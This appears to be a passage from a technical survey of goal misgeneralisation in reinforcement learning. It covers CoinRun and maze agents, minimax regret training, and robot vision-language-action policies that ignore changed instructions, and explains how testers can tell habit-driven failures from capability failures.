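HIRO's single-goal test doesn't reveal that the ant always walks to the far end of the corridor. Drawing goals from the whole corridor shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify this habit, because with HIRO's success radius, this ant and one that never leaves the start both score 15%.

To find out which failure it is, the tester can keep the start fixed, change the goal, and record where each episode ends. The table shows two imaginary ants that start at $(0,0)$:

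| Goal given | Ant with a habit ends at | Ant that gets stuck ends at |
|---|---|---|
| $(16,0)$ | $(0,16)$ | $(16,0)$ |
| $(16,16)$ | $(0,16)$ | $(16,8)$ |
| $(0,16)$ | $(0,16)$ | $(16,8)$ |

Each ant succeeds at one goal in three. Even their success maps have the same value, zero, at the goal $(16,16)$. Only the end positions show that one ant walked too far and the other not far enough.

The same records show how much the goal affects the ant's behaviour. For $K$ well-separated goals, the tester can calculate

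$$F = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}\Big[\Pr(\text{ends at } g \mid \text{given } g) - \Pr(\text{ends at } g \mid \text{given another goal})\Big].$$

For any goal-blind policy, the two probabilities are equal and $F$ is zero. The ant with a habit has $F = 0$, and the ant that gets stuck has $F = 1/3$. But an ant that can't move at all also has $F = 0$, so the tester still needs the end positions to tell it apart from the ant with a habit.

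The ant's end positions don't fully explain why it went there. An ant that doesn't know the way to a goal might fall back on a familiar route. The tester could check this by starting the ant a few steps from the goal with nothing in the way. If the ant still leaves for $(0,16)$, not knowing the way is an unlikely explanation.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this failure in experiments, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still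 avoiding the dangers on the way.

Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated a goal-blind baseline, which is how often the agent would have collected an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin probably had some influence on it.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent do much better, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted how often each agent died or got stuck on ordinary training levels, which separated capability failures from cases in which the agent reached the end without the coin.

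They then tested whether the agent had learned to run right or to go to the wall that the coin had always been next to. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it, it passed through and kept going right.

In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the training cheese at random within a region around the corner, which they enlarged in steps. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So a little variety in the training goals may not be enough to break a habit.

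None of these agents receives a separate goal input. The coin or cheese is part of the scene image, and the agent has to learn from reward alone that this object is the goal. A goal-conditioned ant trained on only one goal would have just as little reason to use its goal input. But hindsight relabelling normally gives the ant many different goals, so the CoinRun result doesn't show that goal-conditioned policies usually have this problem.

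Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to separate the two failures. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$: an agent heading for some place, or a "device" that merely reacts to what is in front of it. If $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the trajectory under each explanation, averaged over possible goals and possible devices, then goal misgeneralisation means low reward together with

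$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

On a 20-by-20 grid, trajectories to the wrong place had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for trajectories that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these trajectories to imitate each failure, so the result checks the definition but does not test trained policies. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

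### How rare the revealing levels can be

In CoinRun, 2% of levels was enough, but a smaller share might also work. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of "distinguishing" levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the habitual target there can reduce the agent's reward. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

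Ordinary training does little to correct a habit that rarely lowers the score. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and a share $\alpha$ of levels is distinguishing. A mouse that earns nothing in these levels but does perfectly in all the others has an average score at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If $\alpha$ is 1%, that gap is at most one percentage point, and training may well stop there. A test on 100 levels from the same distribution wouldn't help much either, since there is a 37% chance that none of them is distinguishing.

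Minimax regret training tries to find these levels. Regret is the gap between what the best policy would earn in a level $\theta$ and what the current policy earns:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

The agent trains on levels that an adversary chooses for their high regret. The mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary should keep choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any distribution of the levels available to the adversary.

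Their experiments compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomisation, the standard method, draws levels from a fixed distribution. PLR replays the levels with the highest estimated regret among those it has already drawn. ACCEL also makes small random edits to such levels. The researchers ran all three in three kinds of maze:

- With the cheese usually in the corner, domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the habit. All the regret-based methods managed with 1%, and some with less.
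- With the cheese usually on a dish, where the habit is to go to the dish, domain randomisation managed with 1%.
- In the third maze, a mouse has to collect keys and use them to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so it can learn to collect far more than it needs when they are plentiful. Domain randomisation again needed about 10%.

The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare. PLR can't replay a level it has never sampled, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When such edits were allowed, ACCEL could prevent the habit even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

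Regret is also difficult to estimate. A practical estimate uses the best result the agent has achieved in a level instead of the best possible result. In the maze with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by luck in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were poor and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. With exact values from a graph algorithm, ACCEL counteracted the habit in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Such an algorithm is available for a small maze but not for most realistic tasks.

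The researchers rescored the same episodes with a reward for reaching the habitual target. Agents trained by domain randomisation scored well on this measure in distinguishing levels, which ruled out an inability to navigate. The researchers also mapped success across 122 levels with the same walls and starting position but different cheese positions. Better methods, or more distinguishing levels, increased the share of positions where the mouse succeeded. The habit can therefore be partial, which a test with one or two cheese positions could easily have missed.

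### Which habit an agent learns

When two features of a goal always appear together in training, the agent can rely on either one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel the agent had happened to learn to use for detecting its goal.

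*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young, studied such preferences on a much larger scale. Each agent learned to reach an object such as a red cross in a maze, and most then learned a second goal, such as a black ring. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each tested on 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair. Some pairs included colours or shapes absent from training. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

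The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. On pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice 89.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so no simple rule seems to predict which feature an agent will learn. Agents also kept favouring features of their first goal after learning a second one, even when the second goal had none of them. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's preferences significantly.

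These agents, like the ones in CoinRun, see their targets in the scene and receive no goal input. In many of the test mazes, neither object was the trained goal, so there was no correct choice. The study is therefore better evidence about which habits agents form than about how often those habits cause failures. But it suggests that anyone who trains an agent on one set of goals and then fine-tunes it on another could miss a preference for the old goals by testing only on the new ones.

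### Changing the goal input

When a policy does receive a separate goal input, the tester can change it while keeping everything else the same. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test in a U-shaped maze, where three trained policies succeeded 45.8% of the time over 42 start and goal pairs. When the researchers reversed the goal direction given to each policy, success fell to 0.2%. In a puck-pushing task, the same change reduced success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often.

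A policy that ignored the goal would have scored the same with either input, so these results show that the policy doesn't ignore it completely. They don't show how reliably the robot would go to a different goal. To measure that, the tester has to give the robot another reachable goal and count how often it arrives there.

Researchers have run this kind of test extensively on robot arms that take written instructions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that receive camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output movements. The instruction is the goal input. Many researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four main suites of ten tasks each. The suites vary the layout (Spatial), the object to move (Object), the goal within one scene (Goal) or the length of the task (Long).

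### High scores on familiar scenes

LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects in very slightly different positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes. Models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to almost zero when it moved the objects or changed the task. One partial exception was π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. With the objects in new positions, it still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite, while OpenVLA and the older π0 scored zero.

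Some of the failures clearly came from habit. The arm reached for the place where the object had been during training, even when the researchers had removed the object. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe these as example episodes and don't count them, so we can't tell how many of the zeros came from habit and how many from arms that couldn't handle the new positions.

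Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for two of their ten models:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |

The large drops with a different camera position or starting pose could well be capability failures. *DeRail* (2026) describes a similar contrast in example episodes from other experiments, where the arm moved erratically with corrupted images but still handled objects purposefully with a changed instruction. In one of the episodes with a changed instruction, it carried out a different task.

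The smaller drop with reworded instructions doesn't show that the policy follows them, because the task stays the same and a policy that ignored the words would lose nothing. Fei and colleagues therefore also changed the target to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to pick up the original object.

Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 91.2% with reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% and 83.9% for a model with no extra training on the altered tasks, and cautions that this result doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all variations in language. A high score on reworded instructions shows that new wording has little effect on the robot's performance, but it can't show that the robot would do a different task if asked.

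### When robots follow instructions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a goal-blind baseline by removing the instruction and leaving everything else in place:

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | Without | π0.5, with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 98.0% | 10.2% |
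| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT barely needs the instruction on LIBERO's Object suite because, as *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) explains, each of the ten tasks has its own scene. A robot that recognises the scene can identify the task without the instruction. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

The 10% on the Goal suite is what a robot would score if it always did the same one of the ten tasks. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, found almost exactly this behaviour by checking after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed some task in 94% of episodes, most often putting the bowl on the plate, but it completed the task being scored in only 9%, so the ordinary success rate alone would have greatly understated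 its ability to complete tasks.

Another model, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes when it had no instruction. It touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes, so it may have had a habitual target but lacked the skill to complete a task with it. Jang and colleagues point out that SmolVLA was also the weakest model with normal instructions, so their experiment can't show whether it rarely completed a task because it had no habitual target or because it lacked skill.

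The next step is to give the robot an instruction for something else it could do in the same scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, did this on the Object suite and with real robots, by naming another object that was visible and within reach. Jang and colleagues did it on the Goal suite, as did *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026). The table compares how often two models completed the new task and the original one:

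| Test | Model | New task | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Object suite | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Real robot, six scenes | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, six scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |
| Goal suite | π0.5 | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Goal suite | GR00T N1.7 | 96.0% | 0.0% |

The same two models mostly ignore the new instruction in one suite and follow it in the other, so it would be wrong to say that they ignore language in general. The versions tested differ in their fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the differences are very large and fit the CoinRun and cheese experiments. The models learned to act on the scene when the training scenes made the instruction redundant, and learned to use the words when one scene came with ten different instructions.

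A changed instruction can also affect a robot without redirecting it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction on the Object suite with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. When the instruction named a different object, the arm usually still went to the old one, even though the researchers could read the new object from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. A policy's sensitivity to its goal input is therefore weak evidence that it will pursue whatever goal it receives.

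Fang and colleagues tested whether the robots were simply unable to pick up the other objects. They kept the new instructions but removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene. Average success over three models rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39% to 64%. The familiar object had therefore been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. The robots still failed in 60% of episodes, and many of those failures could be due to inability, especially since the robots often touched the right object without completing the task.

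Testers can collect this kind of evidence without running extra episodes. *ManipScope* (2026) labels each failed pick-up attempt according to whether the robot moved the right object, the wrong one, both or neither more than 5 cm. If the robot moved only the wrong object, it probably chose the wrong target. If it moved only the right one, it probably chose correctly but failed to pick it up. If it moved neither, the tester still has to check where the arm went.

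A robot that reliably follows instructions given at the start of an episode may not follow a new one given partway through, and a test that sets the goal only once can't detect this. *Heed* (2026) switched the instruction partway through episodes, at one of two times. At one time, the robot completed only the old task in 541 of 1,080 episodes and only the new one in 40. At the other, the counts were 786 and 12. In training, an arm already reaching for a bowl would nearly always have gone on to pick it up, so the robot's own movements may cue its next action, as a familiar scene does.
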